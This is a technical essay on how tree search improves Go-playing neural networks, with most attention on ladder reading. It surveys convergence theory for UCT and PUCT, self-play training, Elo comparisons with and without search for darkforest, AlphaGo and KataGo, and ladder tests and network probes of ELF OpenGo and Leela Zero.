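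The search can take even longer, because the further visits return 0.10 only if they follow the refutation. The opponent's refuting move may have a poor average from earlier simulations, which the search has to correct first. Ramanujan and colleagues tested this in artificial games 20 moves deep, where the losing first move looked better on average than the winning one. When the winning strategy was short but the refutation of the losing move was deep, the search needed about 560 simulations if its first estimates favoured the winning move, and about 3,800 if they favoured the losing one.

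An alternative is minimax backup, which uses the value of the best reply instead of the average. It would reflect a refutation at once, but a single wrong evaluation could change the value of the whole line. Ramanujan and colleagues describe simple minimax backup as brittle. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Kocsis and Szepesvári, reports tests in which it also did worse than averaging when both were combined with plain random sampling, although it would have found the right move eventually.

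### Moves outside the list

Some programs search only the few moves their network ranks highest. Darkforest, for example, considered its top three or five. If each turn has 250 legal moves, searching only five of them reduces the number of four-move sequences from about 3.9 billion to 625.

If the critical move ranks sixth, though, the program never searches it. A low prior only delays a move's first visit, but pruning rules the move out however many visits the search has. The opponent's replies are pruned too, so a program can follow a ladder for 40 moves and still get the wrong result because the one move that breaks it was pruned.

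### What theory guarantees

Without pruning, a tree search should find the best move if it runs long enough. Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced the UCT algorithm in 2006 with the classic theorem that, in games of limited length, the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root tends to zero as the number of simulations grows. UCT has no priors, and its exploration bonus is proportional to √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)). A move's bonus grows while the search tries other moves, so the search always returns to it.

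In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found a gap in the proof, which treats certain results within the tree as independent when they are not. They proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to *N*(*s*)<sup>1/4</sup> / *N*(*s*, *a*)<sup>1/2</sup>, and noted that AlphaGo Zero's bonus is similar in form. Their theorem covers one-player decision problems with discounted rewards, so it does not apply directly to Go. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites a later extension to problems in which, unlike in Go, chance affects the result of a move.

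PUCT also keeps returning to every move whose prior is above zero, since its bonus grows with √*N*(*s*). We can't infer much from this about how a search performs with 1,600 visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári obtained encouraging results on random game trees, where UCT needed a number of simulations roughly proportional to *B*<sup>*D*/2</sup> for *B* moves per turn and a depth of *D*. But the winner in those games depended on the sum of all the move values, so a good move usually improved the average immediately. In a ladder, there may be no sign of the right answer until the end.

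In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Coquelin and Munos constructed a much worse case. A single player can stop or continue at each of *D* steps. With 20 steps, the reward for stopping falls by 0.05 per step, from 0.95 at the first to zero at the last, but continuing at every step earns 1. Every continuation looks worse than stopping until the search reaches the end.

In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the proof to PUCT. They consider a search that gives both choices equal priors and has a *c*<sub>puct</sub> of 4. A position with *m* visits gets another only if the position before it has at least (*m*/40)² visits. If one position has a million visits, the position before it needs 625 million, and the one before that needs about 240 trillion. Reaching the end of the 20 steps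 takes more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations, although there are only about a million sequences of 20 two-way choices.

A ladder with an overlooked breaker has a similar structure. Each step adds to what Black will lose if the ladder works, so a value network that misses the breaker rates each further step as worse for Black until it detects the breaker. In practice, the policy network usually gives the forced move a much higher prior than the alternatives, so the search can reach the end of the ladder before the low averages build up. The bound also assumes that the program keeps revisiting finished lines, so it would not apply to a program that marked them as solved.

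### Search traps

Such extreme cases are artificial, but tree search also misses short refutations in real games. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied search traps, positions where a player's last move has given the opponent a forced win. In a level-*k* trap, the opponent needs *k* moves of their own to win. The researchers took positions from grandmaster chess games after 47 moves, counting both players' moves, and found that about 12% were within one move of a trap of level 5 or lower.

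UCT examined as many positions as minimax needed to identify each trap. In one position with a level-5 trap, it rated the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, although the losing move's correct value was −1. In a further test, the search started inside the trap, so every simulation had to pass through it. UCT soon found level-3 wins, but its estimates for level-5 and level-7 traps generally stayed far too high, even with ten times as many positions as minimax. It spent nearly 70% of its time searching deeper than the level-5 win without having worked out the shorter winning line.

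Ramanujan and colleagues considered such traps unlikely in Go because the winner depends on the whole board and games rarely end abruptly. That is reasonable for forced wins, but ladders fit their later definition of a soft trap, in which a wrong move lets the opponent force a large advantage. Starting the D4 ladder without noticing the stone at Q16 is an example. The chess results show that a refutation can be short and still get too few visits, but not how often a modern Go program would make this mistake, since UCT had no policy network to suggest the refutation.

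### Search as a teacher

The target probabilities **π** that AlphaGo Zero's policy network learns to match come from the visit counts at the root of the search:

π<sub>*a*</sub> = *N*(*s*, *a*)<sup>1/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)<sup>1/τ</sup>

The sum covers all legal moves *b*. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most visited move. At τ = 1, which AlphaGo Zero used for the first 30 moves of each self-play game, a move with 800 of 1,600 visits gets a target of 0.5. Training the network on these targets gives the next search better priors, so it can read further with the same number of visits. The results of that search then become new training targets.

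Training the network on search results can teach it about ladders backwards from their ends. At first, a search might solve only ladders with ten moves left. Once the network has learned those results, a search that starts 20 moves from the end needs to read only the first ten, and the process can repeat for longer ladders. This may be one reason why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders so late, though Silver and colleagues did not test it.

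Shah and colleagues proved that a similar cycle produces near-optimal values when a simple method based on similar past positions replaces the neural network. The number of samples it needs grows as (1/ε)<sup>*d*+4</sup>, where ε is the permitted error and *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a position. On a 361-point Go board, that is far too many samples for the proof to provide a practical guarantee.

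The cycle can also preserve errors. In the example above, the critical move had a prior of 0.001 and would have received its first visit only after about 3,600 visits, so a search with 1,600 visits gives it a target of zero. The network computes each move's probability from a score, and training changes that score in proportion to π<sub>*a*</sub> − *p*<sub>*a*</sub>, the target minus the current probability. Here the difference is −0.001, which lowers the score slightly, however good the move is. The next search is even less likely to try it.

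The value network may not correct this, because self-play games don't reach the positions that follow the critical move. Another participant in MikeKyle's thread calls two such networks playing each other "a blind leading the blind situation".

Human game records leave similar gaps. Uberdude recalls a program that had trapped some important stones. Its opponent tried an escape that even weak amateurs know is hopeless, but the network answered wrongly and lost the fight. Uberdude thinks a little search would have prevented this.

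### Noise and forced playouts

To make self-play less repetitive, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors at the root:

*P*(*s*, *a*) = 0.75 *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + 0.25 η<sub>*a*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the network's own probability, and the noise values η<sub>*a*</sub> add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the noise on a few moves. With 361 legal moves, a particular move has about a 0.6% chance of receiving more than a tenth of the noise. When that happens, a prior of 0.001 rises to at least about 0.026, and the critical move in the earlier example gets its first visit after about 40 visits instead of 3,600. Over millions of games, this happens often if the position itself is common enough.

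One visit may not be enough, though. Wu found in informal tests that a good move suggested by noise could receive a bad first evaluation and then be dropped. KataGo's training therefore adds forced playouts, where a playout means a visit. Any root move that has received at least one visit must get at least

*n*<sub>forced</sub> = √(2 *P*(*s*, *a*) *N*(*s*))

visits. Suppose the critical move has a prior of 0.026 and its first evaluations average 0.30, against 0.55 for the best-looking move. In a search with 1,000 visits, it would normally get about three. The rule guarantees at least seven.

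Most moves suggested by noise are bad, so the network should not learn to imitate the extra visits they receive. Before training, KataGo removes up to *n*<sub>forced</sub> visits from each move other than the most visited one, stopping where PUCT would have chosen the move anyway. It also removes any move left with a single visit. A move that turns out well keeps its visits and receives a higher target.

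Neither method guarantees that training improves the policy. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, which proposes changes to AlphaZero's search, notes that a search with noisy priors can fail to improve on the original network.

Long ladders remain difficult for both methods. Seven visits add at most seven positions to the tree, so they can uncover a capture a few moves away but not the end of a 58-move ladder. The noise applies only at the root, so it can't help the search find an overlooked move 40 moves into a line until a self-play game reaches the position where a player could choose that move.

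## Matches between the same network with and without search

The most direct way to measure what search adds is to have a network play itself with search on one side only. Several teams ran such matches between 2014 and 2017, and the side with search won every match, though by very different margins. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from correct reading of ladders and capturing races.

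The margins are easier to compare on the Elo scale, where a player with a lead of *D* points should win a share

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

of games. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. On the KGS server, one amateur dan rank corresponds to roughly 230 points.

### Search with a slow adviser

The 12-layer network of Maddison and colleagues was strong without search. It won 97.2% of its games against GnuGo, a program whose methods predate MCTS. It scored 47.4% against Pachi at 10,000 simulations per move, a search that covers about two million positions. When Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move, the network's score fell to 11.0%.

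The team then combined the network with a tree search and played the combination against the network alone. The search used the 12-layer network only to suggest moves. It evaluated new positions with random playouts that followed simple 3 × 3 patterns, without a value network. With 10,000 simulations per move, the combination won 67.6% of games, a lead of about 130 Elo. With 100,000, it won 86.7%, a lead of about 325 Elo.

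These gains are modest for so much search, probably in part because the network was slow. It took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, while the program ran about 47,000 simulations per second without waiting for it. At those speeds, a search of 10,000 simulations lasts about 0.2 seconds. The network can evaluate fewer than 200 positions in that time, and its first results arrive when most of the search is over. Even with 100,000 simulations, it can evaluate only about 1,800. The search relied on older heuristics for the rest of the tree.

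### Darkforest

Tian and Zhu made the search wait until the network had evaluated each new position. This is slower but ensures that the network's suggestions guide every part of the tree. They tested three networks of increasing strength. The first, darkforest, learned to predict the next move in amateur games. The second, darkfores1, learned to predict the next three moves in professional games. The third, darkfores2, was a version of darkfores1 with better-tuned training. Without tree search, the three networks reached about 1 dan, 2 dan and 3 dan on KGS, and the strongest beat a 6-dan player three times in a row.

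Each network then played 200 games against itself with search added. The table shows the share won by the side with search.

| Simulations per move | Most moves considered per position | darkforest | darkfores1 | darkfores2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 84.8% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 89.6% | 76.4% | 68.4% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 91.6% | 89.6% | 79.2% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 96.8% | 94.3% | 82.3% |

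In the first row, search adds about 300 Elo to the weakest network, 180 to the middle one and 90 to the strongest. Tian and Zhu take this as a sign that weaker networks gain more because search makes up for their weaknesses. The way the search evaluated positions may also have contributed, since all three versions used the same kind of random playouts, which did not improve when the policy network did. As the network's first choices got better, there were fewer errors for the playouts to correct and more good moves for them to overrule.

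The hybrids also did better than the raw networks against Pachi at 10,000 simulations. Darkforest's score rose from 71.5% to 91.2% with 1,000 simulations and up to 20 candidate moves. Some of that rise was unrelated to search, because Pachi was allowed to think during its opponent's turn against the raw networks but not against the hybrids. Turning this feature off raised a smaller raw network's score from 43.3% to 55.7%.

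Jin and Keutzer (2015), in *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go*, avoided this problem by turning the feature off throughout. Adding search with 5,120 simulations per move raised their 12-layer network's win rate against Pachi from 46.0% to 64.4%. It raised a 6-layer network's win rate from 21.8% to 45.5%, about the same as the 12-layer network's without search.

The playouts used small neural networks instead of fixed patterns. A three-layer playout network predicted human moves better than a two-layer one (37.0% against 34.8%), but the program won fewer games against GnuGo with it (66.8% against 74.0%). A playout policy can make better moves on average and still give a more biased estimate of who is winning.

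### Why fewer candidate moves helped

Cutting the list of candidate moves from 20 to three made all three darkforest hybrids stronger. Tian and Zhu say this is because the network's top choices are usually good and a search with fewer moves to try can go deeper along each line.

Tian and Zhu's search method is especially suited to forced lines. At each position, the program added moves to the list in order of probability until their total exceeded 0.8 or the list was full. If the network gave a forced reply a probability of 0.85, the list contained only that reply, and every simulation that reached the position played it. A search can follow a ladder very deeply this way, as long as the network is confident about each move. When Tian and Zhu required at least two moves on every list, performance dropped sharply. Their search did not use the network's probabilities to choose between the moves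 on a list, so a second move would have taken many simulations away from the forced one.

Matches against the raw network don't show the main drawback of searching only a short list of moves, which is that the search can miss the opponent's reply. The raw network always plays its first choice, and that move is always on the list its opponent searches, however short the list is. Human opponents sometimes play moves outside the list. This may be why a list of only two moves gave the best results against the raw network but made the program weaker on KGS.

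For public play, Tian and Zhu used three candidate moves for the first 140 moves of a game and five after that. With 75,000 simulations and about 13 seconds per move, the hybrid reached 5 dan, two ranks above the raw darkfores2. This gain of roughly 460 Elo required 44 graphics processors. A version with 110,000 simulations came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016.

The hybrid still had weak local tactics. Sometimes the critical move to save or kill a group was not among the network's top three or five moves, and the program played elsewhere in the middle of a close fight. The network also rated ko moves too highly. In a ko, the players can take turns capturing a single stone, but a rule forbids recapturing immediately. The program handled single kos reasonably well but played poorly when there were two.

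Tian and Zhu added a simple, separate search module to deal with the raw networks' rare ladder losses. If the ranked bots used this module, darkfores2's 3-dan rank does not measure the network alone.

### AlphaGo's components

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo's components separately and in combination. Each version had five seconds per move on the same hardware. Versions without the policy network used priors from a much simpler policy based on small patterns of stones.

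| Source of the priors | How the search evaluated positions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | No search | 1,517 |
| Pattern policy | Random playouts | 1,457 |
| Pattern policy | Value network | 1,655 |
| Pattern policy | Both | 2,077 |
| Policy network | Value network | 2,177 |
| Policy network | Random playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network | Both | 2,890 |

Adding search to the policy network raised its rating by 660 points when the search used the value network, 899 when it used playouts and 1,373 when it used both. The policy network's input already included the results of a ladder search, so these gains probably understate what search would add to a network without them.

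Five seconds of search did not make up for poor suggestions about which moves to read. The version with the pattern policy and playouts lost 78% of its games to the policy network playing without search.

The ratings come from a whole tournament and can be misleading about a particular pair of versions. By rating, the version with the pattern policy and both kinds of evaluation should have beaten the raw policy network in about 96% of games. When the two played each other, it won only 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 67%. The full program's advantage is much more certain, since it won at least 95% of its games against every other version.

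Silver and colleagues attribute the benefit of combining the two evaluations to their different strengths. The value network estimates the outcome of a game between strong players, while a playout gives the exact outcome of a game between weak ones. If the value network misjudges a capturing race, playouts may still show that one group nearly always dies. Playouts are less useful in a long ladder, which the value network may judge correctly. The average is better than either evaluation alone as long as the two methods tend to fail in different positions.

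AlphaGo's tests also show that the network that plays best without search is not always the best one to guide a search. Without search, the policy network trained by self-play beat the one trained on human games more than 80% of the time, yet AlphaGo was stronger with the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best move. A network that gives nearly all its probability to one move can play well alone but gives the search little guidance when that move is wrong.

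A network's speed also affects how well it plays with search. Without search, a larger network that averaged its results over eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of games against the network AlphaGo used in matches. It won only 5% when used in AlphaGo's search. It took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions in the same time.

### AlphaGo Zero

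The largest reported gain comes from AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues rated its 40-block network at 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. On the same scale, the version of AlphaGo that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144. That version searched with 176 graphics processors but was only slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

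A gap of 2,130 points implies that the raw network would win about five games in a million. No match could measure that directly, and the figure depends on results against players rated between the two. But a similar calculation works well over a smaller gap. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above its close relative AlphaGo Master, which predicts a score of 87%, and it won 89 games in a separate 100-game match.

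AlphaGo Zero's network was far stronger than any of the darkforest networks, yet it gained much more from search. Tian and Zhu found that stronger networks gain less, but the experiments differed in two ways. AlphaGo Zero ran far more than 1,000 simulations per move. At its training speed of 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, five seconds would allow about 20,000. Its search also evaluated positions with the same network's value output, so better training improved both the suggested moves and the evaluations, whereas in darkforest's search it improved only the suggested moves.

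### KataGo and current programs

According to *Cyclic attack*, a page on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, a 40-block KataGo network without tree search plays at about the level of a top-100 European professional. This is the best available estimate of KataGo's strength without search, but the network is several generations old. According to the KataGo project's page, self-play training moved to larger convolutional networks from 2022 onwards and to transformers in August 2026.

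The strength of these newer networks without search is less clear, because KataGo's public ratings come from games with several hundred visits per move. As of November 2026, the highest-rated network with enough games for a reliable estimate was a transformer. Its lead over older networks at equal visits shows that the network improved, but the gain could come from better values, better priors, or both. Without search, the network does not use its value output to choose a move, so its strength may have risen by a different amount.

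According to an estimate on the KataGo page, doubling the program's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo. If each of the nine doublings from one visit to 512 added that much, search would add between 1,350 and 2,250 Elo. AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gain averages about 150 points for each of the roughly 14 doublings from one simulation to 20,000.

Such estimates are rough because the gain per doubling changes with the amount of search. In AlphaGo's hardware tests, the first doubling of search threads added 190 Elo and the fifth added 89. KataGo's ratings may also be slightly inflated because its networks play only each other. On a scale based on professional players, *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates a rating of 3,877 for the team's own transformer program at 32,768 visits, but one rating can't show how quickly the program's strength grew with more visits.

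Better search can also make a program stronger with the same network and number of visits. *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, by KataGo's author (forum name lightvector), reports a gain of about 75 Elo from better search with the same network. At 150 to 250 Elo per doubling of speed, that is equivalent to running the old search 23% to 41% faster.

With search, KataGo can give even the strongest human players a handicap. In *go lives*, Lantz describes a three-game exhibition match in 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 18 points on the board. He lost the first game and won the other two. KataGo was not at full strength because the organisers had turned off some of its features for handicap games and did not let it search during Shin's turns.

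### Two diagnoses of the same weakness

The two early teams reported nearly opposite weaknesses in their raw networks. Maddison and colleagues wrote that their network sometimes handled the whole-board position badly and played as if it had misjudged whether large groups were alive. They thought Monte Carlo search excelled at these global questions. Tian and Zhu found that their networks handled the whole board very well but sometimes failed in basic local fights.

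Much of the conflict comes from wording. One of Tian and Zhu's examples of a local failure is a large connected group that dies in a capturing race. The race may depend on a few liberties in one part of the board, so the cause is local. But losing a large group can decide the game, and a player who thinks the group is alive will misjudge the balance of the whole board. Maddison and colleagues may well have seen the same kind of error and described it by its effect.

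Maddison and colleagues thought search was good for judging the whole board, because thousands of playouts could show that a large group usually died even if no single playout was accurate. Tian and Zhu instead valued search because it builds a model of the particular position, whereas a network relies on patterns from many different games.

Both explanations can be right, but for different positions. If one side of a capturing race has ten liberties and the other has three, even crude playouts will usually get the winner right. In a race of six liberties against seven, one wasted move can change the winner, so the search needs to read the actual sequence. AlphaGo's results fit the first explanation, since playouts added a great deal to a search that already had policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero later became much stronger without playouts, so search can help without them.

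A recent assessment of KataGo is closer to Tian and Zhu's view. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, thinks Shin read tactics better than KataGo in all three games of their match. He thinks the two read at a fairly similar level overall, and that KataGo's main advantage is judging which positions are good. This is one expert's impression of three games, but it concerns KataGo with search. If he is right, judgement is still the program's strongest skill, even with thousands of simulations.

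### Which errors did search remove?

None of these matches recorded why the raw network lost. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much ladders could have contributed. Suppose the two sides are equal except that, in a share *x* of games, the raw network makes a losing mistake that search would have avoided. The searching side wins all of those games and half of the rest, so its win rate is

*w* = *x* + (1 − *x*) / 2 = (1 + *x*) / 2.

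For darkforest's 84.8%, *x* is about 70%, and for darkfores2's 62.8%, it is about 26%. Ladder losses were rare, so they can account for only a small part of either result. Capturing races and other life-and-death fights probably account for more. Some of the gain must also come from small improvements, such as choosing a slightly larger endgame move, which the calculation wrongly counts as corrections of decisive mistakes.

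Changing the rank of player that a network imitates can raise its win rate as much as some searches do. Nine of the input planes used by Maddison and colleagues specify this rank. Without search, their 12-layer network won 49.2% of games against a fixed 10-layer network when imitating a 1-dan player and 67.9% when imitating a 9-dan player. That improvement is about the same size as the gain from 10,000 simulations, but players with the same win rate can make very different mistakes.

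Matches between versions of one network are also a poor way to find errors that search doesn't correct, because both sides may share the same misjudgement, as in self-play. An opponent trained to find such errors is a better test. *Pass attack*, another page on the *Adversarial policies in Go* website, describes opponents that trick KataGo's raw network into passing when it should keep playing. The game ends when both players pass, so the opponent can pass in reply and win on the score. Even a small amount of search prevents this, probably because the refutation is only one move away.

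The researchers then trained new opponents against a version of KataGo that could no longer make this mistake. Those opponents found a different weakness, involving large encircled groups, and could exploit it even when KataGo searched extensively.

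## Tests on collections of ladder positions

To measure how well a program reads ladders, researchers have to collect positions where the right move depends on a ladder and count the program's errors. A match between two versions of a program shows which one is stronger, but not which positions either one misread. Few researchers have run tests on ladder positions, and they differ in how much search they allow and what they count as an error.

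### A tactic learned late

Silver and colleagues drew attention to the problem by reporting that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later than other basics. Their sample games show that the program captured stones greedily after 3 hours of training, like a human beginner, and had learned the fundamentals of life and death after 19 hours, but the researchers did not measure when it learned ladders.

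The paper lists capturing races among the subjects in which the program progressed rapidly. Races can also be long forced lines, so length alone may not explain why ladders took longer to learn. The liberties in a race lie next to the fighting groups, while a ladder can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. But many races are short, and the program may still have made mistakes in the long ones despite its rapid progress.

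### Ladder mistakes during training

Tian and colleagues tracked ladder reading throughout the training of ELF OpenGo. They took the decisive ladder position from each of 100 games that an earlier prototype had played on CGOS, an online server where Go programs play each other. Rotating and reflecting the board gave eight versions of each position, or 800 in all.

Networks from different stages of training then chose moves in these positions, with either 1,600 or 6,400 visits per move. Tian and colleagues plotted the rate of "mistake moves", which they associate with vulnerability to ladders, but did not specify which moves count as mistakes. In their one illustrated example, ELF OpenGo plays Black and runs a ladder that it wrongly rates as profitable. A program can also err by declining a ladder that works, and it is unclear how the test treats that error.

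Before every move, the program ran a search of 1,600 visits, the same number it used in self-play. The test therefore measures the errors that remain after search, not those of the raw network.

Training ran for 1.5 million minibatches of about 2,000 positions each. The learning rate, which sets how far each minibatch moves the weights, was 0.01 for the first 500,000 minibatches, 0.001 for the next 500,000 and 0.0001 for the rest. Ladder play generally improved while the rate stayed fixed, got worse after a cut, and then recovered, although a lower rate normally lets a network make finer corrections. Ladder mistakes continued until late in training.

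Tian and colleagues don't explain the setbacks. Perhaps smaller steps let the network fit the recent self-play games more closely, and those games contained few ladders that tested it. The program's results in whole games also fluctuated but trended upward. It matched the prototype after about a million minibatches and won 60% of games against it by the end.

The published mistake rates appear only in a graph, on a scale that runs to about 60%, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than exact values. The eight versions of a position are also not independent tests. If the true mistake rate were 30%, a sample of 100 positions would give a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 800 independent positions. Comparisons between networks are more reliable than these margins imply, because all the networks were tested on the same positions.

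The positions are also harder than average. Tian and colleagues call them a test suite for difficult ladder scenarios, and they come from games in which a ladder mattered. A 30% mistake rate on this set would not mean that the program misread 30% of all ladders.

### Four times as many visits

Raising the number of visits from 1,600 to 6,400 generally reduced ladder mistakes but did not eliminate them. Other experiments by the same team show roughly how much such an increase in search adds to overall strength. The final network played against itself, with one side using between 800 and 25,600 visits per move and the other using twice as many. The side with more visits won 80–90% of its games as White, but only 55–75% as Black. The benefit of doubling visits for Black almost disappeared at the highest counts.

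White's 7.5-point compensation for moving second probably explains part of this difference. Averaging the two colours should remove most of the compensation's effect. In the slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian gives rounded win rates of 85% as White and 65% as Black. Their average is 75%, or about 190 Elo per doubling. Matches between the final network and the prototype gave about 200 Elo per doubling.

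Going from 1,600 visits to 6,400 is two doublings, which should add about 400 Elo, enough to win ten games out of eleven against the weaker version. The stronger version still made ladder mistakes, so a large gain in strength does not necessarily eliminate them. This does not show that ladder reading improved less than the rest of the program's play, because a win rate and a mistake rate on selected positions are not on the same scale.

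The prototype also won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, using about 80,000 visits per move. Its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly during some of these games, which Tian and colleagues attribute to various weaknesses, including ladders, but the professionals could not hold on to the advantages they gained. Tian also suggests that the program stays strong by choosing moves that avoid ladder trouble. This works as long as a good alternative exists and the opponent can't force the ladder.

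The errors may persist because the program has to learn each length of ladder separately. In its announcement of the results, Facebook AI Research (2019) thought every extra length probably required extra training. Tian's slides sketch a similar process, in which the program runs a ladder and loses, then runs a shorter one and loses, and eventually doesn't run at all. If this is right, mistakes should be more common in ladders longer than those the network has learned. The published results don't separate the 100 positions by length, so they can't confirm this.

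According to the announcement, tree search is also part of the problem, because the probability of picking every correct move in a long sequence is low even if each correct move has a high probability. This is a difficulty when the priors are spread over several moves. But PUCT does not choose moves at random, so the argument is weaker for a network that already concentrates its priors on the forced moves.

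Better training fixed at least one known error. In the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, Uberdude tested a position from a professional game in which version 1 of the network tried to escape from a working ladder. Version 2 briefly preferred the same losing move during its search but had rejected it after a few thousand visits. Uberdude thought version 2 might still play the move if the search stopped at around 1,600 visits.

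### What a frozen network contains

Ju and colleagues tested, without search, whether a network's activations after a single pass contain the result of a ladder. They used two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks. Both were trained to predict moves, using a million games played by strong amateurs on the Tygem server.

The researchers collected 1,655,000 ladder positions from Tygem games (the paper's appendix says 1,665,000). The fleeing group escaped in half of them. They added a new output to each network, called a ladder head, and trained it to return +1 for an escape and −1 for a capture. They froze the rest of the network, so this training could not teach it anything new about ladders. On a separate set of 166,500 positions, the convolutional network scored 59.15% and the mixed network 80.01%.

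The convolutional network's result looks close to guessing, since always predicting an escape would score 50% with balanced classes. But the scoring rule may understate its accuracy, because outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 counted as wrong even if they were on the correct side of zero. Suppose 59% of answers were confidently right, 11% confidently wrong and 30% in between. If 60% of the uncertain answers leaned the right way, accuracy without the threshold would be 77%. Ju and colleagues do not report how many answers were uncertain, so the gap between the networks without the threshold could be larger or smaller than 21 points.

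Each network's score has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, which accounts only for the choice of test positions. Retraining the networks from different random starts might give somewhat different scores.

The ladder head is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict something from a network's internal numbers. If a simple probe does well on new positions, those numbers must contain information about the answer. This does not prove that the network uses the information to choose moves. A probe could correctly predict from the network's numbers that a ladder fails, while the network still gives the losing move a high prior.

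The probe may also work out part of the ladder's result itself. A transformer block can carry details about distant stones to every point on the board, which might make this easier for the ladder head, even if the frozen network never worked out the result. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network with the same design would help show how much of the probe's score comes from the network's training. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the network may hold it in a form the probe can't decode.

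An accurate probe may still rely on a rule of thumb, such as counting the fleeing side's stones in the opposite corner. Ju and colleagues also show one position in which a transformer block gives high weights to both the fleeing stones and the distant stone they can reach. The example is suggestive, but they chose it from many possible positions and parts of the network.

Detecting a ladder's presence is much easier than predicting its result. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) fitted linear probes to every layer of ELF OpenGo and of a weaker network that imitated human moves. The probes were trained to detect whether a position contained a cut, an eye, a wall or a ladder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.98 for ELF OpenGo and 0.96 for the imitation network, with the best results in early layers.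 Simple rules can find such patterns, so these scores don't imply that either network could predict whether a ladder would work. Tomlin and colleagues also stress that linear probing shows correlation, not how a network uses the information.

### The same ladder, working and broken

A small test of Leela Zero gives the most direct comparison of networks before and after search. In the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela, an Australian 3-dan player, compared seven networks from different stages of the project. In both main positions, White can play G4 to put a black stone at F4 in atari and start a ladder towards the upper right. In the first position, the ladder works and G4 is the only good move. In the second, black stones in the upper right break the ladder and G4 is a mistake. Each search used 2,000 visits.

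| Network number | Residual blocks | Prior for G4 when the ladder works | Prior for G4 when it is broken | Visits to G4 when it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 |

The first six networks gave G4 nearly the same prior in both positions, although the change between them reversed the right answer. Five of them even gave it a slightly higher prior when the ladder was broken. Without search, the 40-block network gave it 97% in one position and 3% in the other.

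Search corrected some of these errors. In the broken position, networks 57 and 91 each gave G4 a probability above one half, so without search they would have started the ladder. With search, both selected another move; network 57 switched after a little over 500 visits.

The 10-, 15- and 20-block networks still chose G4 after 2,000 visits. In network 116's search, Black's escape at F5 had a prior of only 6% and received 34 visits. The search followed the ladder for about five diagonal steps. At that point the network rated White's chances at 79%, although the ladder breaker still lay ahead, and the search turned to other moves. The smaller networks did better because they spent more visits on the ladder and discarded the escape less quickly.

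Search could also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the working ladder, G4 was network 45's most probable move, but the search chose C3. It wasted many visits on ataris from the wrong side and did not read the ladder to its end. When Xela let the search run for a million visits, it still chose C3, which received 967,909 visits to G4's 13,831.

Value estimates could be wrong even very near the end of a sequence. In one variation of the working ladder, network 91 gave Black a 69% chance of winning just before White's decisive move. Four visits lowered this to 17%, and after White played the move, the network rated a White win as almost certain. A search that stopped one move earlier would have favored Black.

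Xela also tested whether Black would try to escape after White had correctly started the working ladder. Network 45 gave the escape a probability of 60% and spent 1,977 of its 2,000 visits on it. Network 116 gave it 19% and needed 64 visits to read the whole ladder and reject it. Network 157 needed only 14 visits, because its value estimates began to favor White after a few steps. The 40-block network spent none. A better network can therefore reduce the search a ladder needs, but stopping early in this way also caused the errors in the broken ladder.

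Some networks gave the first escaping move a low prior but gave later escaping moves high priors. Xela suggests that this comes from self-play. Strong networks rarely start bad ladders, so in their training games a player who has already run once is usually right to keep running.

These results do not isolate the effect of network size, because the larger networks came later in the project and had learned from more self-play games. The two positions also differ by more than one stone, since the colours of the stones in the other three corners are reversed. In the same thread, Uberdude suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until it stopped working and checking whether the 40-block network's prior changed at that point. This would help distinguish ladder reading from a learned preference for having friendly stones in the far corner. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* addresses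 the same question by examining Leela Zero's internals.

Another player, Dave Sigaty, found an error in a later network, number 266, by continuing from the working ladder. After White started the ladder, Black played P15, on the ladder's path. The program answered nearby at Q14, which did not restore the ladder. In 1.3 million visits, the search tried Black's escape after Q14 only three times, because the network had given that move a low prior. When Sigaty put the escape on the board, 2,000 visits were enough to lower White's estimated chances.

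Sigaty reported that KataGo's 15-block network handled the position in 252 visits. KataGo's input includes the results of ladder searches by ordinary code, so this is not a fair comparison of network size.

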